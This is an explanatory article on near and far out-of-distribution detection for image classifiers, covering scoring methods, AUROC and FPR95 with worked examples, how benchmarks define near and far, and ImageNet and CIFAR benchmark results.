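# Near and far out-of-distribution detection: why unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect

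## Out-of-distribution detection and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. Inputs that do belong to those classes are in-distribution (ID). The problem arises with any classifier that has a fixed list of answers. For example, an image classifier trained to name 200 species of bird will wrongly give one of those names to a photograph of a truck, or of a bird whose species was not in its training data.

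Both errors have the same cause. The network computes one number per species, converts the 200 numbers into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the species with the largest probability. It has no output for "none of these", so it assigns all of the probability to birds whatever the image shows. An OOD detector computes a score for how unfamiliar the image is and withholds the species name when the score is too high. Researchers call the truck far-OOD because it resembles nothing in the training set, and the unseen bird near-OOD because it resembles the birds in the training set. Detectors miss the unseen bird much more often than the truck.

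*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that a classifier's top probability separates many unknown inputs from known ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the field's name. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) improved on that baseline by rescaling the class scores and slightly perturbing the image. Later work used the raw class scores directly, as well as the network's internal features.

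### Two kinds of shift

The unseen species is an example of semantic shift, in which the set of classes changes, so none of the classifier's labels is correct. A photograph of a familiar species taken through fog is an example of covariate shift. It looks unlike the training photographs, but the correct label is still among the classifier's options. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$.

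The distinction determines what counts as a mistake. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares some forty methods under common rules, classifies a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because a good classifier should still label it "dog". A detector that rejects the photograph has raised a false alarm. Under this definition, an OOD image is one whose class is absent from training, however ordinary the image looks.

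Many test images show both shifts. The truck is a new class, and it also differs from the training photographs in colours, textures and background, so a detector could catch it on appearance alone. The unseen bird was photographed in the same woods with the same kind of camera, so a detector can't rely on such differences.

### From image to decision

A classifier processes an image $x$ in stages. The backbone, which is the trained network itself, turns the pixels into a vector $h(x)$ of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the features. The classification layer then takes a weighted sum of the features for each class $c$. The result is the logit, a raw class score with no fixed range:

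$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function converts the $C$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

An ordinary classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. A detector also reduces the features, logits or probabilities to a single number, the OOD score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the system flags the image as OOD. Otherwise, it keeps the predicted species name.

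Setting the threshold requires no knowledge of the unknown inputs. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set it using only ID data, so that a high fraction of ID images, typically 95%, passes. At 95%, the detector wrongly flags one ID image in twenty as OOD.

### Five basic scores

The scores below are all post-hoc, meaning they use a trained classifier without retraining it. In every formula here, a larger value means the input is more likely OOD. Published versions often have the opposite sign because they are defined as confidences, which are high for ID inputs.

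The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with a minus sign in front:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c \, p_c(x)$$

An image with a top probability of 0.98 scores −0.98 and one with 0.40 scores −0.40, which is larger and so more suspicious. Only the order of the scores matters. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. That is far too confident for noise, but real digits usually received an even higher probability, so noise had the more suspicious score in about 90% of comparisons with a digit.

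Softmax does discard something, though. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (8, 1, 0) and (4, −3, −4) both give a top probability of 99.9%, although the leading class has half the raw score in the second case. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skip the softmax and use the maximum logit:

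$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_c \, f_c(x)$$

Their main reason was that similar classes can lower MSP even when the input is familiar. Suppose a clear photograph fits two gull species equally well, with a logit of 9 for each and 0 for the other 198 species. Softmax gives each gull a probability of about 49%, so MSP is low enough to make a familiar bird look suspicious, while the maximum logit stays high. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between the two scores on a dataset of ten distinct classes, but a large difference on datasets with hundreds of classes.

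The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)}$$

(The original has an extra temperature parameter, which equals 1 here.) The exponential lets the largest logit dominate, so energy behaves like a smoothed version of the maximum-logit score. The two never differ by more than $\log C$, about 5.3 for 200 species. For the ambiguous gull, energy is −9.7 and the maximum-logit score −9. Liu and colleagues also derive the link to softmax:

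$$\log \max_c p_c(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$$

On ID images, the first term on the right tends to be lower and the second higher, so they partly cancel, and the softmax score loses information that either term has alone. In one example, a photograph from the training classes and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant-disease images, uses energy as the OOD score, with the same sign as above.

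The two remaining scores ignore the logits and measure distance in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and then one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the $N$ training images scatter around their own class means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

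The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by its normal variation, whereas Euclidean distance treats equal deviations the same in every direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second.

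All classes share one $\Sigma$ because a single class usually has too few examples for a stable estimate, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen photographs of one species. The full method of Lee and colleagues also perturbs the image and combines distances from several layers of the network, but later refinements start from the simpler form above.

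The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test of normality on the features of their own classifier, and the features failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to unit length, $z = h / \lVert h \rVert$, and takes the distance from the test image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ among the training images:

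$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The experiments used $k = 50$ for a ten-class dataset and $k = 200$ for a hundred-class dataset. Both datasets had 50,000 training images. The drawback is that the detector has to store and search the training features.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) sort detectors into these same two families, logit-based and feature-based, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The two families can fail on different images. A photograph of a bird can be far from every training photograph in feature space and still get a confident label, or be close to them and get an uncertain one.

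### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Researchers compare scores by running a detector on ID and OOD test images and measuring how well the scores separate the two sets. They mostly report two numbers.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image, with a tie counting as half. A detector that guesses at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots correct acceptances against wrong acceptances at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals this probability.

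FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the system accepts as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Liang and colleagues use "positive" to mean ID, so a false positive is an OOD image, such as an unknown bird, that the system accepts as ID.

Suppose two detectors each score twenty photographs of known bird species and five of unseen species. Both give the known birds the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, but their scores for the unseen birds differ. The table shows invented results for both detectors.

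| | Scores of the five unseen birds | Known birds scoring below each | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10.5, 15.5, 22, 25, 28 | 10, 15, 20, 20, 20 | 85% | 40% |
| Detector B | 14.5, 16.5, 17.5, 18.5, 22 | 14, 16, 17, 18, 20 | 85% | 80% |

There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one known and one unseen bird. Detector A gives the unseen bird the higher score in 10 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 85 of them, so its AUROC is 85%. Detector B has the same AUROC, since 14 + 16 + 17 + 18 + 20 = 85. FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 known birds, so the threshold lies between 19 and 20. At that threshold, detector A accepts two of the five unseen birds (10.5 and 15.5), for an FPR95 of 40%, and detector B accepts four, for an FPR95 of 80%.

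So two detectors with the same AUROC can differ by a factor of two in how many unknowns they let through. Unseen birds that rank above most of the known ones raise detector B's AUROC, even though they fall just short of the threshold.

Published results contain milder disagreements between AUROC and FPR95. When Liu and colleagues tested a ten-class classifier on pictures of house numbers, the softmax score had a slightly better AUROC than energy (91.89% against 90.96%) but a worse FPR95 (48.49% against 35.59%). Detectors can also have similar FPR95s and different AUROCs. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, averaged over five OOD datasets, the Mahalanobis and energy scores had FPR95s of 37.94% and 38.02% but AUROCs of 86.50% and 93.05%. The two measures agree more often than not, as *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) found for medical records, although one pair of detectors in that study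 had similar AUROCs and clearly different FPR95s.

The main argument for reporting FPR95 is that a deployed detector has one threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticises the field for paying too little attention to the choice of threshold. A weakness of FPR95 is that a few difficult ID images determine it. If the two highest-scoring known birds in the example were badly lit and scored 26 and 27 instead of 19 and 20, detector A's AUROC would fall from 85% to 81%, while its FPR95 would rise from 40% to 80%.

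Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". The choice does not affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but it does affect FPR95. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, and so does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning. Under their convention, the threshold must catch 95% of the unknown inputs, and FPR95 is the share of known inputs flagged by mistake. In the example, this means catching all five unseen birds. Detector A then flags ten of the twenty known birds (50%) and detector B only six (30%), so the ranking of the two detectors reverses. FPR95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

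Neither number depends on how common unknown inputs are, but in use this strongly affects the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 photographs show an unseen species, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40% with ID as positive. It flags 6 of those 10, along with about 50 of the 990 known birds, so roughly one alarm in nine is correct.

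## What "near" and "far" mean

A detector's AUROC also depends on which unknown images the test contains, and researchers choose those images using different definitions of near and far. Some researchers go by the dataset an image comes from, others by the distance between class names in a taxonomy, the distance in a model's features, or how hard the images are to detect. The truck is far and the unseen bird is near under all of these definitions, but many images in actual benchmarks are near under one definition and far under another.

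### Pairs of datasets

Researchers usually train a classifier on one public dataset and take the unfamiliar inputs from another. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of a hundred other classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is conventionally considered near and SVHN far. Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that both CIFAR datasets show specific objects, whereas digits, textures and scenery differ from CIFAR-10 in meaning and in low-level image statistics.

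*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first version of their benchmark, used a different criterion. It calls a dataset near if only its classes differ from the training data, and far if its appearance obviously differs too. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the near group includes FashionMNIST, because its pictures of clothing have a similar background style, even though clothing is very different from digits in meaning.

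Labelling a whole dataset "near" or "far" is also coarse, because some of its classes may resemble the training data more than others. CIFAR-100 contains leopards, which resemble the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, and oak trees, which resemble nothing in it. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues therefore label this pair "near and far" in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020). Some images counted as out-of-distribution are mislabelled and belong to a training class. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists the CIFAR-10 images that a CIFAR-100 detector most readily accepted, and at the top are a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Foxes and kangaroos are CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept these images.

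*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) takes both its training images and its near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, which sorts its classes into groups of five related ones. The benchmark trains a classifier on two classes from each group and uses the other three as near-OOD. Because this requires a new classifier trained on the reduced set of classes, the benchmark can't assess existing classifiers.

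### Distance in a taxonomy

Classes from different datasets can be compared using WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) did this in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They tested a classifier trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, on images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects. Some ImageNet classes closely match scene classes. If the classifier labels ImageNet's "alp" as "mountain", for example, most users would accept the answer. Recalcati and colleagues therefore count an ImageNet class as ID if it is similar enough to some scene class, and as OOD otherwise.

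They measure similarity by averaging three scores based on positions in WordNet. One of the three, the Wu–Palmer similarity, compares the depth of two concepts with the depth of their closest shared ancestor:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{depth}(\text{shared ancestor})}{\text{depth}(a) + \text{depth}(b)}$$

Suppose two gull species lie at depth 12 and their deepest shared ancestor is at depth 11. Their similarity is 22/24, or 0.92. If a gull and a truck both lie at depth 12 and their deepest shared ancestor is at depth 4, their similarity is 8/24, or 0.33.

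Depending on the cut-off, 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet classes became ID. But WordNet distances don't reflect the link between a scene and the objects in it. "Bed" and "bedroom" are far apart in the tree because one is a piece of furniture and the other is a room, although almost every photograph of a bedroom shows a bed. Recalcati and colleagues also sorted the classes by hand, and 356 became ID.

The two sortings produced tests of different difficulty. The maximum-logit score had an AUROC of 66% to 69% on the WordNet versions and 76% on one hand-sorted version, though part of that difference may come from a third dataset that the hand-sorted version adds. When the unknowns were house numbers, the AUROC was 99%. Recalcati and colleagues suspect that some of their hand labels reward the classifier for its own biases, for instance when it assigns an animal to a scene based only on the animal.

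Researchers grade text in a similar way. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for language classification, uses four grades: unseen classes from a familiar category, classes from other categories of the same dataset, text from another domain, and gibberish.

A taxonomy can't capture purely visual resemblances. For example, the scene classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes "bank vault", apparently because they are round.

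### Distance in a model's features

Researchers capture such resemblances by measuring distances between images in the feature space of a separate large model. They usually use CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) that maps images and text into the same space.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to the sorites paradox, since no particular amount of difference makes an image OOD, just as no particular grain of sand turns a heap into a non-heap. The paper therefore grades images by degree, with separate grades for class and style. To separate the two, Long and colleagues used text, which is easy to edit. In "a sketch of a gull", for example, they could change "gull" and keep "sketch", or the reverse. From many such edits, they learned a rotation of CLIP's text features that puts class in one half of the vector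 and style in the other, and they applied the same rotation to image features. A test image's semantic shift is its distance to the nearest ImageNet image in the class half, and its covariate shift is the corresponding distance in the style half. Each shift has eight levels, which gives 64 groups of test images.

Feature distances can contradict the conventional grouping. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) groups datasets as near, mid or far using four distances computed from CLIP features, and it puts SVHN in the mid group for CIFAR classifiers. SVHN is the farthest dataset when the calculation compares whole datasets, but only moderately far when it compares images with the individual ID classes. The choice of distance can therefore change a dataset's group even when the model is the same. Two groups may also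 be too few. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for models that locate objects in images, adds a third, "farther", for the unknowns shown to a model trained on driving scenes.

### Measured difficulty

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so diverse that almost any object resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore found it hard to define near and far by meaning, so they sorted the OOD datasets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this split.

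Winkens and colleagues measure difficulty without a detector. Their confusion log probability (CLP) reflects how often a classifier mistakes an unknown class for a known one even after training on labelled examples of both. They train $N_e$ classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together. For a test image $x$, the average probability that these classifiers give to class $k$ is

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N_e} \sum_{j=1}^{N_e} \hat{p}_j(\hat{y} = k \mid x)$$

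The CLP of a set $D$ of OOD test images adds up this probability over all ID classes $C_{\text{in}}$, averages the sum over the images, and takes the logarithm:

$$\text{CLP}(D) = \log\left( \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \, \sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x) \right)$$

The table shows an invented example with two classifiers, two photographs of an unseen gull species and two of a truck. Each entry is the total probability that a classifier assigns to the known bird species.

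| Photograph | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen gull, first photograph | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Unseen gull, second photograph | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Truck, first photograph | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| Truck, second photograph | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0005 |

The gull averages 0.20, so its CLP is log 0.20 = −1.6. The truck averages 0.001, so its CLP is −6.9. A CLP closer to zero means the class is nearer to the training data. Because the averaging comes before the logarithm, two gull photographs at 0.40 and zero would also give −1.6.

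With CIFAR-10 as ID, Winkens and colleagues measured a confusion log probability (CLP) of −1.93 for leopards and −5.34 for oak trees. Read as natural logarithms, these correspond to confusion probabilities of about 15% and 0.5%. The classes of CIFAR-100 range from −7.4 to −0.8 and those of SVHN from −12.1 to −7.6, so the farthest class in the "near" dataset is about as far away as the nearest class in the "far" dataset. CLP also depends on which dataset is ID. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the range is only −4.5 to −2.6.

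CLP requires labelled examples of the unknowns, which a deployed detector would not have. It is still useful for describing a test, and *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses it this way.

### Hard cases

The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues counts photographs of pure texture as far, which is consistent with the CLIP distances. A taxonomy of objects can't show whether these photographs are near or far, because "striped" doesn't name an object. A close-up of stripes could even show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues), a second 2024 paper from the sorites group, notes that researchers still disagree about whether it is meaningful to test an object classifier on a completely different type of data.

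A plant species missing from ImageNet seems like a near case, since ImageNet includes a few plants. Yang and colleagues put iNaturalist, a dataset of species photographs, in their near group for ImageNet. Their far group consisted of textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues used a different criterion and moved iNaturalist to the far group because detectors did well on it.

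A sketch of a dog, like a blurry photograph of one, is ID under the label rule, but whether a detector should flag it is less clear. In their study of semantic difference space, Long and colleagues trained a classifier on 300 kinds of objects in five visual styles and tested it on a sixth. When the sixth style was crude line doodles, the classifier named only 14.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 69.4% in familiar styles, and the softmax score separated doodles from familiar images with an AUROC of 80.4%. For clip art, accuracy was 61.7% and the AUROC only 53.0%. Each flagged doodle counts as a false alarm under the label rule, but a user would probably prefer the alarm to the classifier's answer, which is wrong for about six doodles in seven.

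The same paper shows that an unseen dog breed can be near-OOD for one classifier and ID for another. Long and colleagues trained one classifier on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another on the same breeds merged into a single class alongside 99 other classes. On 26 new breeds, the softmax score had an AUROC of 74.0% for the first classifier and 51.4%, close to chance, for the second. The new breeds are ID for the second classifier because they belong to its merged dog class.

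Researchers disagree more about a medical image with an unfamiliar artefact. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that a system should tolerate changes in the camera or in image compression and flag only changes in meaning, and that what counts as meaning depends on the context. Winkens and colleagues think the answer depends on the application, and want features that remain sensitive to the imaging process. Their medical example of near-OOD is a patient with an atypical combination of diseases, and their example of far-OOD is a broken sensor, which is not a new class. One reasonable test is whether the diagnosis can still be read from the image. A mark in the corner of a scan doesn't prevent that, but a mark across the lesion may make it impossible to justify any label.

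Finally, suppose a classifier identifies bacteria from their DNA, and biologists discover a new species after the classifier was trained. The species is OOD, but its date of discovery doesn't indicate how far it is from the training data. It could belong to a genus with a dozen species in the training data or to a branch with none. Biologists must classify the species before anyone can compute a taxonomic distance, and CLP requires labelled samples. Only a feature distance is available when the classifier first receives DNA from the species.

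Near-OOD detection is also related to open-set recognition, anomaly detection and work on adversarial examples. Open-set recognition has the same goal and, according to Yang and colleagues, differs only in its test, which splits the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. Anomaly detection usually treats all normal data as a single class and looks for any departure from it, including a scratch on a familiar product. An adversarial example is typically an image of a known class, altered slightly to make the classifier fail, so its correct label is still one the classifier can choose.

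### Is "near is harder" true by definition?

If researchers call a dataset near because detectors do badly on it, then detectors do badly on near datasets by definition. The ImageNet groups of Zhang and colleagues are open to this objection. The performance gap between the near and far groups shows that some datasets are harder than others for many detectors, but not that resemblance to the training data is the reason. The objection does not apply to their CIFAR groups, which they based on image content.

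CLP is a less clear case because it measures difficulty for classifiers that have seen labelled examples of the unknowns, and a detector that has seen none could find other classes hard. Winkens and colleagues found that detection did get worse as CLP rose, and that on some of the nearest classes a detector without their training method did worse than chance. This is an empirical result, though not a very surprising one, because two classes that a classifier confuses even after training on both probably look much alike.

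Taxonomic and feature distances can be computed without running a detector, so they allow a proper test of the claim that near inputs are harder to detect. The 64 groups in the sorites study provide such a test. Long and colleagues found that the AUROC of the softmax score rose by about 5.6 points with each level of semantic shift, or some 39 points from the lowest level to the highest. Most other detectors showed a similar trend. The claim barely held for GradNorm, which scores the size of a gradient, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features. They gained only 1.3 and 0.8 points per level, respectively.

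The nearest-neighbour score had the steepest rise, at 6.6 points per level, but this is weaker evidence than the result for the softmax score, which doesn't use a nearest-neighbour distance. The level of shift is itself a nearest-neighbour distance, computed in CLIP's features instead of the classifier's, so some of the agreement comes from how the two are defined.

The choice of test images can introduce a subtler circularity. In their work on semantic difference space, Long and colleagues advise choosing unknowns that differ from the ID data in ways the training labels separate, and treating results on other unknowns with caution. This advice is sound for an unseen dog breed, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should still label "dog". But a wolf has no correct label in CIFAR-10, and it may differ from a dog only in ways the network didn't need to learn in order to separate the ten classes. Excluding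 wolves would remove one of the hardest near cases from the benchmark and make near-OOD detection look easier than it is.

### More than one axis

The sorites study suggests that a single scale from near to far is not enough to describe unknown inputs, because an unfamiliar style can make an unknown class either harder or easier to detect. On real photographs, a larger change in style made unknown classes slightly harder to detect, by about two AUROC points per level for the softmax score. On generated images with extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, a larger change made unknown classes easier for many methods to detect.

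In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector's score can be used to identify the kind of unfamiliar image it was given. They gave CIFAR-10 detectors five kinds: adversarial examples, mirrored images, images with 20% of the pixels blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits. The scores for each kind differed from the ID scores but overlapped heavily with those for the other kinds. The softmax score separated ID from OOD with an average AUROC of 82.6%. A small network trained to predict the kind of image from that score was right only 37.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common kinds.

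Combining the scores of all the standard detectors raised this to 70.8% on CIFAR-10, close to the 71.3% of the paper's own method. That method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and records several measures of how well the model reconstructs the image at different noise levels. The existing scores combined therefore contained most of the missing information on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet, where they reached 33.7% and the new method reached 62.0%.

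Jaziri and colleagues also prove that any single score misses some changes in the distribution of images. If many different images share the same score, some can become more common and others rarer without changing the distribution of scores, and a detector that uses only the score can't detect the change. The same argument applies to a list of several scores, unless the list identifies the image completely, so the case for using more than one score depends mainly on the experiments.

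Only two of the five kinds, the butterflies and the digits, are new classes, so a detector that rightly accepted the mirrored images would have a lower AUROC in this test. The difference between a new class and an altered image of a known one also matters after an input is flagged. Jaziri and colleagues note that some flagged data should be discarded, while other data could help the model learn. A biologist would delete a spoiled photograph of a known bird and keep a clear one of a new species, but both photographs can have the same OOD score.

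## How large the gap is

On ImageNet, the best standard detector for one common network ranks a far-OOD image as more unfamiliar than a known image about 96% of the time, but does so for a near-OOD image only about 78% of the time. This difference comes partly from what detectors can do and partly from how researchers assembled the test images.

### The ImageNet benchmark

These figures come from the ImageNet part of OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The classifier is trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The in-distribution test set is 45,000 ImageNet validation images, and the out-of-distribution images come from five other datasets.

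SSB-hard, in the near group, is the harder half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its classes come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and their difficulty was judged by distance in WordNet. The other near dataset is NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) chose its 64 classes to be varied and challenging, then checked every image by hand and removed any that showed an ImageNet class, even partly. More than half of the classes are species, and the rest include foods, places and household objects.

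The far group has three datasets. The iNaturalist set shows plant species that ImageNet lacks, and Textures shows patterns such as stripes. OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers judged to be outside ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Group | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 49,000 | 980 classes from ImageNet-21K |
| NINCO | Near | 5,879 | 64 hand-checked classes |
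| iNaturalist | Far | 10,000 | 110 plant species |
| Textures | Far | 5,640 | 47 kinds of pattern |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 17,632 | Mixed photographs |

A group's result is the plain average over its datasets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which is eight times larger.

### Near and far results

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tests 18 post-hoc detectors on this benchmark as baselines for PLUS, an add-on it proposes for near inputs. The table shows results for seven of them on two networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that classifies 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that reaches 81.1%. Five of the detectors are the basic scores described earlier. The other two are ASH, which discards the weaker activations inside the network before computing the logits, and Mahalanobis++, which scales the feature vectors to unit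 length before measuring the Mahalanobis distance.

Shin and Kim built on the OpenOOD code, which treats OOD as positive, so FPR95 in this table is the share of known images that a detector mistakenly flags as OOD. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) uses the same five datasets but treats known images as positive.

Each cell gives the near result, then the far result, in percent.

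| Detector | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | ViT-B/16 AUROC | ViT-B/16 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (MSP) | 76.0 / 85.2 | 65.7 / 51.5 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 81.9 / 51.7 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 / 89.6 | 67.9 / 38.2 | 68.3 / 83.5 | 92.3 / 79.2 |
| Energy | 75.9 / 89.5 | 68.6 / 38.4 | 62.4 / 79.0 | 93.2 / 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 / 74.1 | 85.4 / 63.0 | 79.0 / 92.7 | 66.1 / 29.9 |
| Nearest neighbour (kNN) | 68.6 / 90.3 | 74.2 / 34.3 | 73.9 / 90.7 | 70.7 / 32.3 |
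| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 63.3 / 19.5 | 53.2 / 51.6 | 94.4 / 96.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.7 / 95.1 | 69.1 / 20.4 | 79.9 / 93.3 | 65.6 / 24.9 |

On ResNet-50, all 18 detectors had a lower AUROC on near images than on far ones. The difference ranged from 9.2 points for the softmax score to 21.7 for the nearest-neighbour score. On ViT-B/16, every detector except ASH also had a lower AUROC on near images. ASH was close to chance on both near and far images.

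A detector's results depend heavily on the network. On near images, the plain Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance with ResNet-50 but among the best with ViT-B/16, while ASH shows the reverse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors work poorly with transformers because their designers had convolutional networks in mind. A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee better detection, since the softmax score does slightly worse on near images with ViT-B/16 than with the less accurate ResNet-50.

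### What better detectors have gained

The softmax score dates from 2016, so it is a natural baseline for measuring progress. On ResNet-50, ASH is the best of the 18 detectors for both groups, improving on softmax by 2.2 AUROC points on near images and 10.5 on far ones. That removes about 9% of softmax's shortfall from a perfect 100% on near images and 71% on far ones. The gap between the groups therefore grew from 9.2 points with softmax to 17.6 with ASH.

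Progress on ViT-B/16 was more even. The best near result is 80.1%, from a variant of Mahalanobis++ called RMDS++, and the best far result is 93.3%, from Mahalanobis++. These are gains of 6.6 and 7.3 points over softmax, so the gap hardly changed, from 12.5 points to 13.2. All of these gains are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of 18 detectors after seeing the test results favours those that scored well by chance.

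Zhang and colleagues also tested post-hoc detectors on three smaller benchmarks. ImageNet-200 uses 200 of ImageNet's classes and the same unknown images. The two CIFAR benchmarks have two near datasets of object photographs, and a far group of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table again gives near and far AUROC, here for softmax and the best post-hoc detector for each group.

| Known classes | Softmax | Best post-hoc detector |
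|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 90.6 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 81.1 / 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 83.7 / 93.9 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the near results have improved by less than one point and the far results by four or five. The gap between near and far results is much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it is reversed for the softmax score. Nine of the twenty post-hoc detectors had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100's near group than on its far group, though for some the difference was within a point. The gap is large and consistent only on the ImageNet benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues grouped those by difficulty, whereas they grouped the CIFAR benchmarks by content.

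Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near images has been slower not only because they are harder, but also because earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far datasets. The benchmark may add to this problem, since all 1,763 unknown images it provides for tuning detectors to ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, a far dataset.

Changing how the classifier is trained can instead improve detection more for near images than for far ones. AugMix trains a network on randomly distorted and blended copies of its training images. Combined with ASH, it raised the near AUROC on ResNet-50 from 78.2% to 82.2%, and the far AUROC only from 95.7% to 96.1%. Far detection had little room left to improve, but the result shows that near detection could still get better.

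### SSB-hard and NINCO

The near average combines two datasets with very different results. For each dataset, the next table gives Shin and Kim's AUROC for softmax, then for the best of the 18 detectors on that dataset.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.1 / 73.0 | 68.9 / 73.1 |
| NINCO | 80.0 / 83.5 | 78.1 / 87.2 |
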